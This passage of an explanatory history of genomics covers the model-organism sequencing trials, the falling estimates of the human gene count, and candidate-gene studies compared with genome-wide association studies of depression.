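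The saving has since shrunk. UK Biobank, a British study of half a million volunteers, first sequenced the exomes of about 470,000 of them. By 2023, when sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000, it had also sequenced the whole genomes of about 490,000.

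## Yeast, worm and fly as trials

Before any laboratory sequenced human DNA on a large scale, biologists tried the whole-genome approach on smaller genomes. These trials let them practise the technique on successively larger genomes and gave them organisms in which to study what genes do. Researchers can remove a gene from a yeast cell, a worm or a fly to see what goes wrong, which they cannot do in a person, and many human genes have relatives in these organisms. The National Research Council committee considered this kind of comparison "essential for interpreting the information in the human genome" and wanted it to run in parallel with the human work. The choice of organisms therefore had scientific reasons beyond the political calculation that Martin Rechsteiner saw in it.

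| | Yeast (1996) | Worm (1998) | Fly (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sequenced | 12 million | 97 million | 120 million |
| Groups | 92 European laboratories and 5 larger centers | 2 centers | Celera and the public fly projects |
| Method | Clone by clone | Clone by clone | Whole-genome shotgun |
| Predicted protein-coding genes | 5,885 | 19,099 | 13,601 |
| Share with no known function | About 50% | About 58% | 54% |
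| Share of the sequence in coding regions | Almost 70% | 27% | 20% |

The shares with no known function are only roughly comparable, because each project had its own test for what counted as a clue.

### Yeast and the genes geneticists had missed

Baker's yeast is a single-celled organism, but like a human cell it keeps its chromosomes in a nucleus. Geneticists had studied it for decades, and when the sequencing project began they had identified perhaps 1,000 of its genes. Goffeau, Barrell and colleagues (1996), in *Life with 6000 Genes*, found 5,885 likely protein-coding genes in the complete sequence. By that count, question-driven genetics had missed about five genes in six. Kell and Oliver put the share missed in well-studied organisms at only about 40 percent. The figure of 1,000 leaves out any genes that biologists found during the years of sequencing.

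Biologists had already been looking for some of the missing genes. Several groups had searched hard for the yeast gene for gamma tubulin, a protein that helps organize the cell's internal skeleton, and it turned up on chromosome XII. Biologists had also asserted that yeast lacks the histone H1, until the sequencers found its gene on chromosome XVI. A partial catalogue might have included either gene by luck, but it could not have supported a claim that a gene was absent.

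Goffeau and colleagues suggested one reason why geneticists overlook genes. Yeast appears to have spare copies of many genes, but some of these copies may be necessary only in conditions that a laboratory does not reproduce, such as life on a rotting fig. A geneticist who disables such a gene in the laboratory sees no effect.

The project also tested whether small laboratories could sequence a genome. The European network's 92 laboratories produced 55 percent of the sequence, and five medium-sized or large centers produced the rest. According to NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, the groups agreed in 1993 to divide the work instead of competing, and sometimes reassigned DNA to teams that could handle it. When the network and a large center both sequenced the same 170,000 letters, each made one or two errors per 100,000. The network's most productive laboratories each finished 200,000 letters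 a year with two or three people and almost no automation. That is 67,000 to 100,000 letters per person a year, within the range the National Research Council committee had assumed for a single worker in 1987.

### The worm, clone by clone

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is the millimeter-long roundworm whose cell divisions John Sulston had followed. Worm researchers began with a physical map of its genome, which was nearly complete by 1989. *Genomics in C. elegans*, a 2005 review, credits the map with helping to persuade James Watson to include the worm in the HGP. Two groups, one at Washington University in St. Louis and the other led by Sulston in England, began sequencing the genome in 1990 with a pilot project of 3 million letters. In 1992 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gave £46.5 million to set up the Sanger Centre, where Sulston's group would sequence the worm and contribute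 to the human genome, according to yourgenome's *The pilot project for the Human Genome Project*.

That same year, a paper on three clones, or roughly 120,000 letters, counted as a milestone. By 1998 the groups had sequenced 97 million letters, more than 99 percent of the genome by their estimate, with fewer than one error in 10,000 almost everywhere. According to the Human Genome Project Information Archive, the total was 2 million reads of 500 letters, which works out to about tenfold coverage.

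The clones caused more trouble than the sequencing. About a fifth of the worm genome was available only as large fragments grown in yeast, and samples of these fragments always contained some yeast DNA. The researchers put off sequencing them until the yeast genome was finished, so that they could recognize and discard the yeast sequences.

The worm also allowed a direct comparison between genome sequencing and the cDNA approach. Yuji Kohara's group in Japan had made 67,815 expressed sequence tags, which came from an estimated 7,432 genes. In *Genome Sequence of the Nematode C. elegans*, the C. elegans Sequencing Consortium (1998) compared these tags with its 19,099 predicted genes and found matches for only about 40 percent of the genes. Some of the unmatched genes may have been false predictions, although the consortium's own analysis did not support that explanation. The consortium concluded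 that a complete inventory of genes requires examining the genome directly. The low match rate is good evidence for that view because the tag collection was large.

The consortium also wrote that it would "almost certainly" use the same approach if it started again. It wrote this seven months after Craig Venter announced his rival plan for the human genome, and its two centers were committed to mapped clones. The worm results show that clone-by-clone sequencing worked on an animal, but can't show that it was the better choice.

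### The fly and the shotgun

Celera tested the whole-genome shotgun on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* before using it on human DNA. The fly's genome has about 180 million letters. Nobody could sequence a third of it, which consists mainly of short sequences repeated many times near the middle of the chromosomes, so the project aimed at the other 120 million. Celera worked with the publicly funded Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project and other groups. They began in May 1999 and published in March 2000.

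Adams, Celniker and colleagues predicted 13,601 genes in *The Genome Sequence of Drosophila melanogaster*. Biologists had characterized about 2,500 in nearly a century of fly genetics. To check how complete the sequence was, Adams and colleagues searched it for 2,783 genes that other biologists had already sequenced at least in part, and found all but a handful. They could not assign a function to 7,576 of the 14,113 RNA transcripts they predicted from the genes.

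Celera had made about 3.2 million reads, most of them in pairs. The public groups supplied end reads from larger clones and sequenced mapped clones separately. In *A Whole-Genome Assembly of Drosophila*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues reported assemblies with and without the sequence from the mapped clones. In the large scaffolds, which held more than 95 percent of the assembled sequence, adding it reduced the gaps from 1,887 to 1,434 but filled in only 0.13 percent more of the genome, so most of the assembly came from the shotgun reads. This comparison was a cleaner test of the shotgun method than Celera's first human assemblies.

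They also tried using fewer reads, at 6.5-fold coverage. This was less than half of what they had but more than Celera later used for the human genome. The scaffolds still spanned nearly the same length, but the number of gaps rose to 7,111.

Most of the errors were in repeats. Myers and colleagues compared their assembly with a region of 2.9 million letters that other researchers had already sequenced carefully. About 0.005 percent of the letters differed outside repeats and 0.38 percent within them, almost 80 times the rate. All 15 larger discrepancies also involved repeats, though a few seemed to be real differences between flies.

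The October 2000 version of the fly sequence still had about 1,300 gaps, according to the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project (BDGP). To close them, the public groups sorted Celera's reads into clone-sized sets and finished each set separately, as BDGP's *Release 2.5 Drosophila Genomic Sequence* describes. The fly trial therefore supported James Weber and Gene Myers's view of how to produce a draft quickly and Phil Green's view of how to finish one.

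### Removing every yeast gene in turn

Once they had the yeast sequence, biologists could try to find out what each gene does by deleting it. A consortium of yeast laboratories did this for nearly every gene. For each one, they made a piece of DNA that makes cells resistant to an antibiotic and has ends matching the sequences on either side of the gene. Yeast cells readily swap the gene for this piece. The researchers then added the antibiotic, which killed the cells that had not made the swap. They left out some genes nearly identical to others, according to *Characterization of the yeast ionome*, a study that used the resulting strains.

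*Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that about 5,000 yeast genes are dispensable and about 1,000 are essential. *From sequence to function* puts the number of essential genes in the reference strain at 1,033. Yeast can therefore survive losing any one of about five-sixths of its genes, which helps explain why geneticists had missed so many.

"Dispensable" here means only that yeast cells could live without that one gene on rich food in a laboratory. Zhang and Ren (2015), in *Why are essential genes essential?*, distinguish genes that are essential only under certain conditions from pairs in which the cell can lose either gene but not both. *From beer to breadboards*, a 2024 review, cites experiments in which deleting supposedly nonessential genes measurably affected the cells' fitness. Testing every pair of the 5,000 dispensable genes would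 take about 12.5 million strains, so even in yeast a complete set of single deletions covers a small part of the possible deletions.

Other laboratories could order the strains and use them to study their own questions. *A proteome-wide yeast degron collection for the dynamic study of protein function* describes one study in which researchers stained the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, and picked out the strains in which they looked abnormal. Many of the genes deleted in those strains were directly involved in shaping mitochondria or passing them on to daughter cells. A 2001 commentary, *Genome-Wide Generation of Yeast Gene Deletion Strains*, predicted that the collection would open yeast research to laboratories that did not specialize in it. The collection thus gave small laboratories, which the HGP's critics had wanted to protect, a tool that few of them could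 have made alone.

But the list of functions is still incomplete. In 2007 two yeast researchers predicted that it would be nearly finished by about 2020. In 2025, according to *Yeast gene of unknown function YGL081W is involved in DNA damage response*, nearly 950 of more than 6,500 possible genes, about one in seven, still had no known function. Some sources give lower numbers, such as the 722 "uncharacterized" genes in a table from *From beer to breadboards*, but SGD's *Genome Snapshot*, a summary from the main yeast database, uses that label to describe how certain biologists are that a gene makes a protein, not whether its function is known. Fission yeast, a distant relative, is in a similar state, with 616 genes of unknown role out of 5,058, according to *PomBase in 2026*.

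Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023), in *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?*, argue that the discovery of new yeast gene functions began to slow just when the genome was published. They searched about 100,000 articles for the names of yeast genes. In the late 1990s, about 300 genes a year appeared in the literature for the first time, compared with about 30 a year a quarter of a century later. Some of this decline was inevitable, because by 2023 only 640 of the 6,691 genes on their list had never appeared. An article can also mention a gene for the first time without reporting the discovery of its function.

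Their other measure, which is harder to explain away, divided one point per article among the genes the article named. By 2023, 2,087 genes had not yet accumulated one full point, and the number reaching one point each year had been falling since 2000. About 45 percent of all the points belonged to just 235 genes. Biologists had a complete list of genes but mostly went on studying the ones they already knew. This doesn't show that the sequence was useless for finding functions, since nobody knows how many they would have found without it.

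Another difficulty with the deletion strains is that it is much easier to show that a gene matters than to work out what it does. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* combined many screens of the collection and examined 688 uncharacterized genes. Deletion had at least ten strong effects for 527 of them, but only 46 genes had a pattern of effects clear enough to suggest a function.

### What carries over to the human genome

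A method that failed on yeast would have had little chance of working on human DNA. Success on yeast was weaker evidence, because it carried over to the human genome only to the extent that the two genomes differed just in length.

A method that worked for yeast could be impractical for the human genome because of its length alone. If all 92 laboratories in the European yeast network had worked as fast as the best of them, together they would have sequenced about 18 million letters a year, and the 3 billion letters of the human genome would have taken them more than 160 years. Goffeau and colleagues were proud of the network, but they doubted that small laboratories would do much of the sequencing in future.

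The human genome also has far more repeats, which make up roughly half of it, compared with about 9.5 percent of the fly assembly. The human genome is 25 times as long as the part of the fly genome that Celera assembled, but contains about 130 times as much repetitive DNA. Human repeats can also be much longer. The fly's most common repeats are 7,000 to 9,000 letters long, short enough for the paired reads from Celera's 10,000-letter fragments to span. Assembling the fly genome therefore could not show how the method would handle large numbers of the long human duplications that had worried Green.

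Introns made genes harder to find. Only 4 percent of yeast genes have any, so a computer can find most yeast genes by looking for long uninterrupted stretches of code. In the worm, where the average gene has five introns, the prediction program exactly located 92 percent of the introns it was tested on. For the fly, one program predicted 13,189 genes and another 17,464. Adams and colleagues trusted the lower figure more, because the program behind it was designed for flies and did better in a region that biologists had studied closely. Fly introns average only about 500 letters, whereas introns make up more than 99 percent of the human gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which is over 2 million letters long. No single trial could show how well the programs would work on such genes, but gene-finding became less certain from yeast to worm to fly, as the share of coding DNA fell from almost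 70 percent to 27 and then 20. That trend was some warning of the difficulty in humans, where the share is 2 percent or less.

The smaller organisms were also limited as tests of what human genes do. In 1996 nearly half of the proteins known to be defective in human inherited diseases resembled a yeast protein, so yeast was good for studying the basic machinery it shares with human cells. But yeast has no nerves, blood or embryos, and a resemblance often shows only what kind of chemical job a protein does. A stronger test is to put the human gene into a yeast cell that lacks its own version and see whether the cell recovers. By 2024, *From beer to breadboards* listed 2,696 human genes with a counterpart in yeast, and 599 human genes that could replace a yeast gene or be replaced by one.

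## The predicted and the actual number of genes

When the Human Genome Project began, biologists expected to find about 100,000 human genes. The newest catalogue lists fewer than 20,000 that code for proteins, about as many as the sequencers predicted in the worm. The National Research Council committee's 1988 plan included the figure of 100,000, which then became part of the project's official goals. *Open questions* (Salzberg, 2018) quotes those goals as including "the location of the estimated 100,000 human genes".

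### Where the 100,000 came from

In 1964 the geneticist Friedrich Vogel estimated that the human genome had room for 6.7 million genes by dividing its 3 billion letters by the length of a typical gene. He took that length to be about 450 letters because the two kinds of protein chain in hemoglobin have 141 and 146 amino acids, each encoded by three letters of DNA. Vogel found the number "disturbingly high", but nobody yet knew about introns or the long stretches of DNA between genes.

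A similar calculation, often attributed to Walter Gilbert, produced the estimate of 100,000 genes. It divided the genome's 3 billion letters by 30,000 letters per gene, introns included. Dunham (2000), in *The Gene Guessing Game*, checked this against chromosomes 21 and 22, the first human chromosomes that researchers finished sequencing. The length was about right, since the genes there averaged at least 28,000 letters. But the calculation left no space between genes, and genes covered only 32.4 percent of the sequence on these two chromosomes. With that correction, the same calculation gives about 35,000 genes.

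Some older experiments had already suggested a lower number. Biologists had estimated how many different RNA messages mammalian cells contain by measuring how long the RNA took to pair with matching DNA, which takes longer when the RNA is more varied. According to Dunham, the textbook *Genes IV* concluded from this work that humans probably have 20,000 to 40,000 genes and certainly no more than 100,000. The next two editions gave the upper limit of 100,000 as the estimate.

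### Islands, tags and a pufferfish

In 1993 Francisco Antequera and Adrian Bird estimated the number of human genes from the number of CpG islands, stretches of about 1,000 letters that lie at the start of many genes. In these islands, a C is followed by a G more often than in most human DNA. Antequera and Bird used an enzyme to separate the islands from other DNA, measured how much island DNA there was, and estimated that the genome has 45,000 islands. About 56 percent of the genes then in the databases had one, so they divided 45,000 by 0.56 and got about 80,000 genes.

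Bird's group later counted the islands more accurately in *Orphan CpG Islands Identify Numerous Conserved Promoters in the Mammalian Genome* (2010), which found about 25,500 in humans and reported that 59 percent of genes start in one. If there are 20,000 genes, fewer than 12,000 of the islands are at the start of a gene. The 1993 estimate was too high both because it included too many islands and because it relied on the assumption that every island marks a gene.

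Other researchers estimated the total number of genes from expressed sequence tags, the short readings of cDNA that Craig Venter had made popular. A computer first groups overlapping tags into clusters. Researchers then work much as ecologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose they know N genes in full, have C clusters, and find that M of the clusters match known genes. If the known genes are a fair sample, they make up the same share of the clusters as of all G genes, so M/C = N/G, and G = NC/M.

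For example, if 2,500 of 20,000 clusters match a set of 5,000 known genes, the known genes are taken to be an eighth of the total, which gives an estimate of 40,000 genes. The estimate stays the same if every gene has split into two clusters, because the number of clusters and the number of matches both double. But 20,000 extra clusters made from stray non-coding DNA would double only the number of clusters, and the estimate would rise to 80,000.

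In June 2000, *Nature Genetics* published two estimates based on tags in the same issue. Brent Ewing and Phil Green, the critic of whole-genome shotgun sequencing, estimated 35,000 genes. Liang, Holt and colleagues (2000), in *Gene index analysis of the human genome estimates approximately 120,000 genes*, got more than three times as many. Both groups had removed contaminated tags from very large collections, but their calculations differed. Liang and colleagues had to estimate how many clusters of tags came from the same gene. Dunham suspected that they had underestimated this number, because tags from opposite ends of a long message do not overlap and so form separate clusters.

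He also noticed that the tags matched 80.5 percent of Ewing and Green's known messages but only 54.8 percent of Liang's. A group that believes its tags cover fewer of the genes must add more to its estimate to account for the genes they miss. But this difference alone would raise an estimate by only about half, so most of the gap must have come from how the groups counted clusters.

The same issue carried an estimate based on the pufferfish *Tetraodon*, a relative of the one Sydney Brenner had chosen for its compact genome. Hugues Roest Crollius and his colleagues at Genoscope, the French sequencing center, translated fish and human DNA into the proteins it would encode and looked for similar stretches. Sequences that match in two distantly related species are mostly parts of genes. They found 42,066 matches in 42.4 percent of the human genome, which scales to about 99,000 for the whole genome.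 Tests on known genes suggested that 89 percent of matches lay in working genes and that each gene had 2.58 to 3.18 of them. These figures gave an estimate of 28,000 to 34,000 human genes.

This method could have missed genes with no counterpart in fish, but its estimate was still too high, as was every other estimate published that year.

### The bet

Roest Crollius presented his result at Cold Spring Harbor in May 2000. Ewan Birney, who was helping to build the gene database Ensembl, remembers thinking, "This guy's mad!" Birney then went around the meeting with a notebook and asked people to bet on the number of protein-coding genes. Ledbetter and Utz's *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)* counts more than 460 bets over the next three years, some for more than 200,000 genes. Genome Biology (2003) reported that bettors had to write their numbers in the notebook and that the laboratory took no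 bets by phone or e-mail.

Birney said the bets were high because people assumed that a human must need more genes than the worm, an animal with about a thousand cells. John Quackenbush, one of Liang's co-authors, bet on 118,253 and called his number "guaranteed to be absolutely wrong". Dunham asked readers to put $5 on 40,000 for him.

Lee Rowen of the Institute for Systems Biology won half of the $1,200 with a bet of 25,947 genes, against an official count of 24,847. She had helped to sequence a gene on chromosome 14 that was about 1.8 million letters long. This led her to look for other very large genes, and she concluded that the average gene was longer than people thought, so the genome had room for fewer genes. One of the two runners-up, Olivier Jaillon, was a co-author of the pufferfish paper.

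Roest Crollius later wondered whether the bet had been a mistake, because newspapers could ask why scientists with so much public money were guessing at a number they were supposed to find out. Science (2003) reported that researchers had admitted they were nowhere near a final gene count but had decided to name a winner anyway. Birney thought 3,000 of the genes in the official count might be pseudogenes, which are defective copies of genes.

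### The count falls

At a press conference on the draft sequence in June 2000, Richard Durbin of the Sanger Centre said there were 38,000 confirmed genes and perhaps another 75,000 that computers had predicted. Walgate reported in *How many human genes?* that Durbin expected the final number to be closer to 38,000. In February 2001 the public consortium estimated 30,000 to 40,000. Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome*, reported 26,588 genes with strong evidence and about 12,000 with weak evidence.

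In 2004 the consortium described its finished sequence and lowered the estimate to between 20,000 and 25,000 genes. NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Describes Finished Human Genome Sequence* (2004) called this "a surprisingly low number for our species". Michele Clamp, who had worked on Ensembl with Birney, lowered it with her colleagues to about 20,500 in 2007. GENCODE (2012), a consortium that maintains one of the main gene catalogues, listed 20,687.

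The gap-free sequence of 2022 added about 8 percent to the known length of the genome, but *The status of the human gene catalogue* (Amaral, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2023) reports that it added only 140 protein-coding genes. In June, GENCODE (2026) published release 50 of its catalogue, which has 19,442 protein-coding genes.

| Year | Basis | Protein-coding genes |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | HGP draft | 30,000 to 40,000 |
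| 2001 | Celera draft | 26,588, plus about 12,000 with weak evidence |
| 2004 | Finished HGP sequence | 20,000 to 25,000 |
| 2007 | Clamp and colleagues | About 20,500 |
| 2012 | GENCODE release 7 | 20,687 |
| 2022 | Gap-free sequence | Just under 20,000 |
| 2026 | GENCODE release 50 | 19,442 |

### How other species exposed false genes

Much of the decline came from merging fragments of the same gene and deleting entries that were not genes. False genes get into a catalogue easily. Three of the 64 possible triplets of DNA letters mark the end of a protein, so a gene-finding program looks for long runs of triplets without one of these stops. In random DNA, the probability that 100 triplets in a row contain no stop is (61/64)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.8 percent. A random sequence as long as the human genome would therefore contain more than 2 million such runs, counting both strands and every possible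 starting point for reading the triplets.

Comparing the human genome with another species' genome helps programs find genes because natural selection preserves working proteins. If a mutation deletes one letter from a coding sequence, every later triplet shifts, the protein usually fails, and the mutation tends to die out. Human and mouse versions of a gene therefore mostly keep the same reading frame, while non-coding DNA collects insertions and deletions of any length. *Science* listed 45,000 predicted human genes for GENSCAN, which used only the human genome, and 25,600 for Twinscan, which also used the mouse genome.

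Clamp and her colleagues applied this test to genes already in the catalogues. After removing pseudogenes and other errors, they still had many "orphans", which had the features of genes but no counterparts in mice or dogs. The orphans had none in chimpanzees or macaques either, although the human and chimpanzee gene sets were otherwise almost the same. Clamp's group thought it implausible that so many new genes had evolved in our lineage in the short time since it split from that of chimpanzees, and concluded that the orphans were chance runs of triplets.

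Requiring every human gene to have a counterpart in other animals would wrongly exclude those that only humans have, but the resulting error seems to be small. In 2009 David Knowles and Aoife McLysaght identified three human genes that had arisen from non-coding DNA since our lineage split from the chimpanzee's, and estimated that there were about 18 such genes in all.

A newer test avoids the problem by comparing the DNA of different people. Some DNA changes alter a protein, while others, called silent changes, do not. In a real gene, selection keeps many of the altering changes from becoming common. In *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) looked for groups of supposed genes in which altering changes outnumbered silent ones by more than two to one among both rare and common variants. This pattern is a sign that selection is not preserving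 a protein. Using this and other warning signs, they concluded that as many as 3,000 genes in the main catalogues may not code for proteins.

They also explain that such entries last because researchers get more credit for finding a gene than for removing one, and because nobody can prove that a stretch of DNA never makes a protein.

### A result that nobody had set out to find

Biologists learned that people have about as many protein-coding genes as a worm by sequencing both genomes and trying to list all the genes. No laboratory had set out to test this idea. Supporters of discovery science had hoped for this kind of result.

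Biologists had reason to suspect a low number before they had the whole genome. Estimates based on the RNA experiments in *Genes IV*, Ewing and Green's tags and the pufferfish were all below 40,000 genes. But other estimates from the same kinds of evidence were two to four times as high, and it was hard to tell which to believe without long stretches of finished sequence. Dunham's group, for example, searched the finished sequence of chromosome 22 again with new data and found only 17 genes it had missed, which made a total of 100,000 genes very unlikely.

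The low count also raised the question of how people manage with so few genes. Rowen and the public consortium both pointed to alternative splicing, in which a cell joins the exons of one gene in different combinations to make several proteins. GENCODE now lists 172,117 distinct protein sequences, more than eight per gene. But Amaral and colleagues warn that many of the spliced messenger RNAs may not produce working proteins, so it is still unclear how much alternative splicing explains.

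### What counts as a gene

Birney had to define a gene before he could take bets on the number. He began with a simple rule, but people kept asking about odd cases, and he added a footnote for each.

Some of those cases still change the total by hundreds. A cell sometimes copies two neighboring genes into one long RNA, and annotators have disagreed about whether this "readthrough" is a separate gene. GENCODE's total of 19,442 excludes 665 readthrough genes, and including them would bring it to 20,107. GENCODE also lists 412 segments that immune cells cut and join to make genes for antibodies and similar proteins. Each segment codes for part of a protein and is not a complete gene. Maquedano and colleagues merged the three main catalogues and found 21,871 protein-coding genes in at least one and 19,268 in all three. Of the 2,603 in dispute, 669 were readthrough genes and 429 were immune segments.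 More sequencing would not settle those disputes, which are about how to classify DNA whose sequence the annotators agree on.

Researchers agree much less about genes whose final product is RNA. GeneSweep counted only protein-coding genes. GENCODE listed 9,640 genes for long non-coding RNAs in 2012 and now lists 35,885, almost twice its number of protein-coding genes. A rival catalogue, CHESS, had 21,856 non-coding genes in 2018, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Its makers described much of the RNA they had examined as "transcriptional noise", which is RNA that cells copy from DNA by accident.

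Amaral and colleagues would call a stretch of DNA an RNA gene only if its RNA has a function in the cell or organism. Nobody can yet count RNA genes by that definition, because most of the listed RNAs have no known function and biologists cannot predict their functions from their sequences, though they often can for proteins. Annotators therefore list RNAs before establishing what they do, and the catalogues overlap rather little.

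In 2024 GENCODE added 17,931 human genes, mostly for long non-coding RNAs. It reported that the new genes showed signs of natural selection and contained DNA variants linked to people's traits. These patterns across thousands of genes are evidence that some of them have a function, but do not show which ones.

Better data can make genes harder to count. Annotators usually treat overlapping RNAs as products of one gene and use the gaps between RNAs to separate genes. Sequencing more and longer RNAs reveals more that span those gaps. Amaral and colleagues expect that the usual rule would eventually join all the genes on a chromosome into a single "super gene". Humans have 24 kinds of chromosome, so a strict count would then give 24 genes.

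## Chosen genes against whole-genome scans

A catalogue of genes does not show which ones affect disease risk. Geneticists have searched for the genes behind common diseases in two ways, by testing genes they chose for biological reasons and by scanning the whole genome. They used both methods on the same diseases, so this is the closest genetics has come to a direct comparison of hypothesis-driven research and discovery science.

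### What family studies could and could not find

For disorders caused by a single gene, geneticists often needed neither method. They used linkage in families to find the genes for cystic fibrosis, in 1989, and Huntington's disease, in 1993. These successes support the critics who had asked only for better maps. But they do not support starting with a hypothesis about a gene, because a linkage study can cover every chromosome without researchers choosing a gene in advance.

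Linkage works much less well for common diseases such as diabetes and depression. Many genes and the environment contribute to these diseases, and each gene has only a small effect, so two affected relatives may well not share any particular variant. Risch (2000), in *Searching for genetic determinants in the new millennium*, wrote that the methods that had worked for rare syndromes were failing to find the numerous genes behind common diseases.

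### Testing a chosen gene

A candidate-gene study starts from a theory of the disease. Many antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the signaling molecule serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, so psychiatrists suspected its gene, *SLC6A4*, of contributing to depression. Researchers next pick a place in or near the gene where people's DNA differs. Near the start of *SLC6A4*, some people have an extra 44 DNA letters, a difference large enough to detect with simple equipment. The researchers determine which version each patient and healthy volunteer carries and compare the frequencies in the two groups. If chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time, they report an association.

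A small laboratory could test a chosen gene for a link to disease with a few hundred people, and many did. *Recent human evolution has shaped geographical differences in susceptibility to disease* reports that by December 2010 one database listed more than 51,000 association studies of human diseases and 11,501 genes linked to some disease, more than half the number of protein-coding genes. Some of the entries came from genome-wide scans, but together, researchers' choices had not narrowed the list of candidate genes very much.

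### Scanning the genome

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) makes the same comparison at hundreds of thousands of places in the genome. Most of these are single DNA letters that differ from person to person, called single-nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs. Researchers don't have to test all of the about 10 million common SNPs. Neighboring variants tend to be inherited together, so one SNP can represent a whole block of DNA.

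To use this shortcut, geneticists needed to know where the SNPs lie and which ones are inherited together. The reference genome gave them the positions. The International HapMap Project, a sequel to the HGP, identified the SNPs that are inherited together by recording more than a million SNPs in 269 people from four populations. It published its map in 2005, and companies made chips that could read a well-chosen set of SNPs from one DNA sample. Linkage studies had needed only a sparse map of markers, but the scans depended on the whole-genome sequence.

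In a whole-genome scan, researchers run each participant's DNA on a chip and compare patients with healthy people at every SNP. They adjust for ancestry, because a variant that is common in one population will seem linked to any disease that is also common there. They then check the best results in new groups of people.

A million tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 50,000 false associations. Researchers therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept only results that chance would produce fewer than 5 times in 100 million, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas got this threshold in 1996 by imagining tests of both versions of five variants in each of 100,000 genes. Their gene count was wrong, but researchers kept the threshold because the HapMap data suggested that common variation in Europeans amounts to about a million independent tests.

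### How many positive findings are true

The reliability of a positive finding depends on the share of tested genes or variants that are really involved (π), the power of the study (P), which is its chance of detecting a real association, and the threshold (α). Out of all tests, a fraction πP are true positives and a fraction (1 − π)α are false ones. The share of positive findings that are true is therefore

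πP / (πP + (1 − π)α).

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 chosen genes is involved in the disease for which researchers chose it, and that each test has a power of 0.2 and a significance threshold of 0.05. In 100,000 tests, 100 genes are involved, and the researchers detect 20 of them. The other 99,900 tests produce 4,995 false positives, so only about 0.4 percent of the positive findings are true.

Now suppose that researchers scan a million variants with the same power, and that only 1 in 10,000 is involved. Again there are 100 real associations, and the researchers detect 20. At the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, they can expect one false positive in every 20 scans, so more than 99 percent of their findings are true.

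| | Threshold | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tests of chosen genes | 0.05 | 20 | 4,995 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 tests of chosen genes | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0.005 | 99.98% |
| Scan of a million variants | 0.05 | 20 | 49,995 | 0.04% |
| Scan of a million variants | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0.05 | 99.75% |

At the same threshold, choosing genes improves the odds tenfold over a scan in this example. The stricter threshold improves them a millionfold, but a study then needs about 17 times as many people to keep its power at 0.2.

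For depression, a power of 0.2 was generous. The strongest variant in a large 2018 scan had an odds ratio of 1.044, so a letter found on 50 percent of healthy people's chromosomes would be on about 51 percent of patients'. Researchers would need about 34,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 0.05 threshold. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 psychiatric studies from 2000 to 2009 that tested whether a chosen gene changes the effect of the environment, and the median study had 345 participants. A study of that size would have about a 6 percent chance of detecting the 2018 variant and a 5 percent chance of a positive result if the variant had no effect, so its result would provide almost no evidence either way.

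### What happened to the chosen genes

Before geneticists could scan whole genomes, they noticed that reported links between genes and disease often failed to replicate. Hirschhorn and colleagues (2002), in *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies*, found more than 600 reported associations between common variants and disease. Of the 166 studied at least three times, only 6 held up consistently, meaning that at least 75 percent of the follow-ups were positive. According to *Genetics in psychiatry*, the most consistent findings included *APOE* in Alzheimer's disease and *CCR5* in HIV infection.

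Six out of 166 is a better result than it sounds, because follow-up studies can miss real associations. If their power is 0.2, a real association has only about a 3 percent chance of passing at least three out of four. Well over half of the other 160 associations turned up again at least once. *Meta-analysis of genetic association studies supports a contribution of common variants* (Lohmueller, Pearce and colleagues, 2003) then pooled the data on 25 associations from 301 studies. The follow-up studies supported 8 of the 25, mostly with very modest effects. That is about a third, far more than 0.4 percent. These associations may have been better than average, since other laboratories had thought them worth repeating many times, but the result suggests that 1 in 1,000 is too pessimistic for the best-chosen genes.

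Pooling published studies can also mislead, because laboratories may not publish negative results. In Duncan and Keller's review, 96 percent of new findings were positive, but only 27 percent of replication attempts were. The failed attempts had larger samples than the successful ones.

Depression became the best-known case. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version of the *SLC6A4* variant. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. *The Genetics of Major Depression* counts almost 200 genes that researchers had tested by 2013, though few groups' findings agreed. Researchers had pooled the results for 26 of the genes and found 7 significant.

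In 2019 Keller's group at the University of Colorado tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression. The group registered its plan in advance and used data on up to 443,264 people in a single test. For 16 of the genes, it could examine the variant that earlier researchers had favored. It tested whether these variants were associated with eight measures of depression, and whether childhood abuse, adult trauma or poverty changed their effects. The significance threshold was 0.05 divided by 16, far looser than in a whole-genome scan.

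One variant, in the gene *COMT*, passed on one measure, but its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. The group had run more than 120 tests of this kind, so one pass is about what chance would produce. The group found no interactions with the environment. The 16 genes included five of the seven that had looked significant in the pooled studies, among them *SLC6A4*, and none of the favored variants in those five passed.

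Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. Keller's group replied that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 65 percent in the same data, so the measures could detect a real effect. The group's simulations also showed that it would have found effects as large as those reported in small studies even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records had been assigned at random.

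### What the scans found

Early scans did no better at finding genes for depression. In 2013 a consortium combined scans of more than 9,000 patients and found no association that passed the significance threshold. Psychiatrists kept adding participants, and *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types* (2025) covers 688,808 people with depression and more than 4 million without. The 697 associations lie in 635 regions of the genome.

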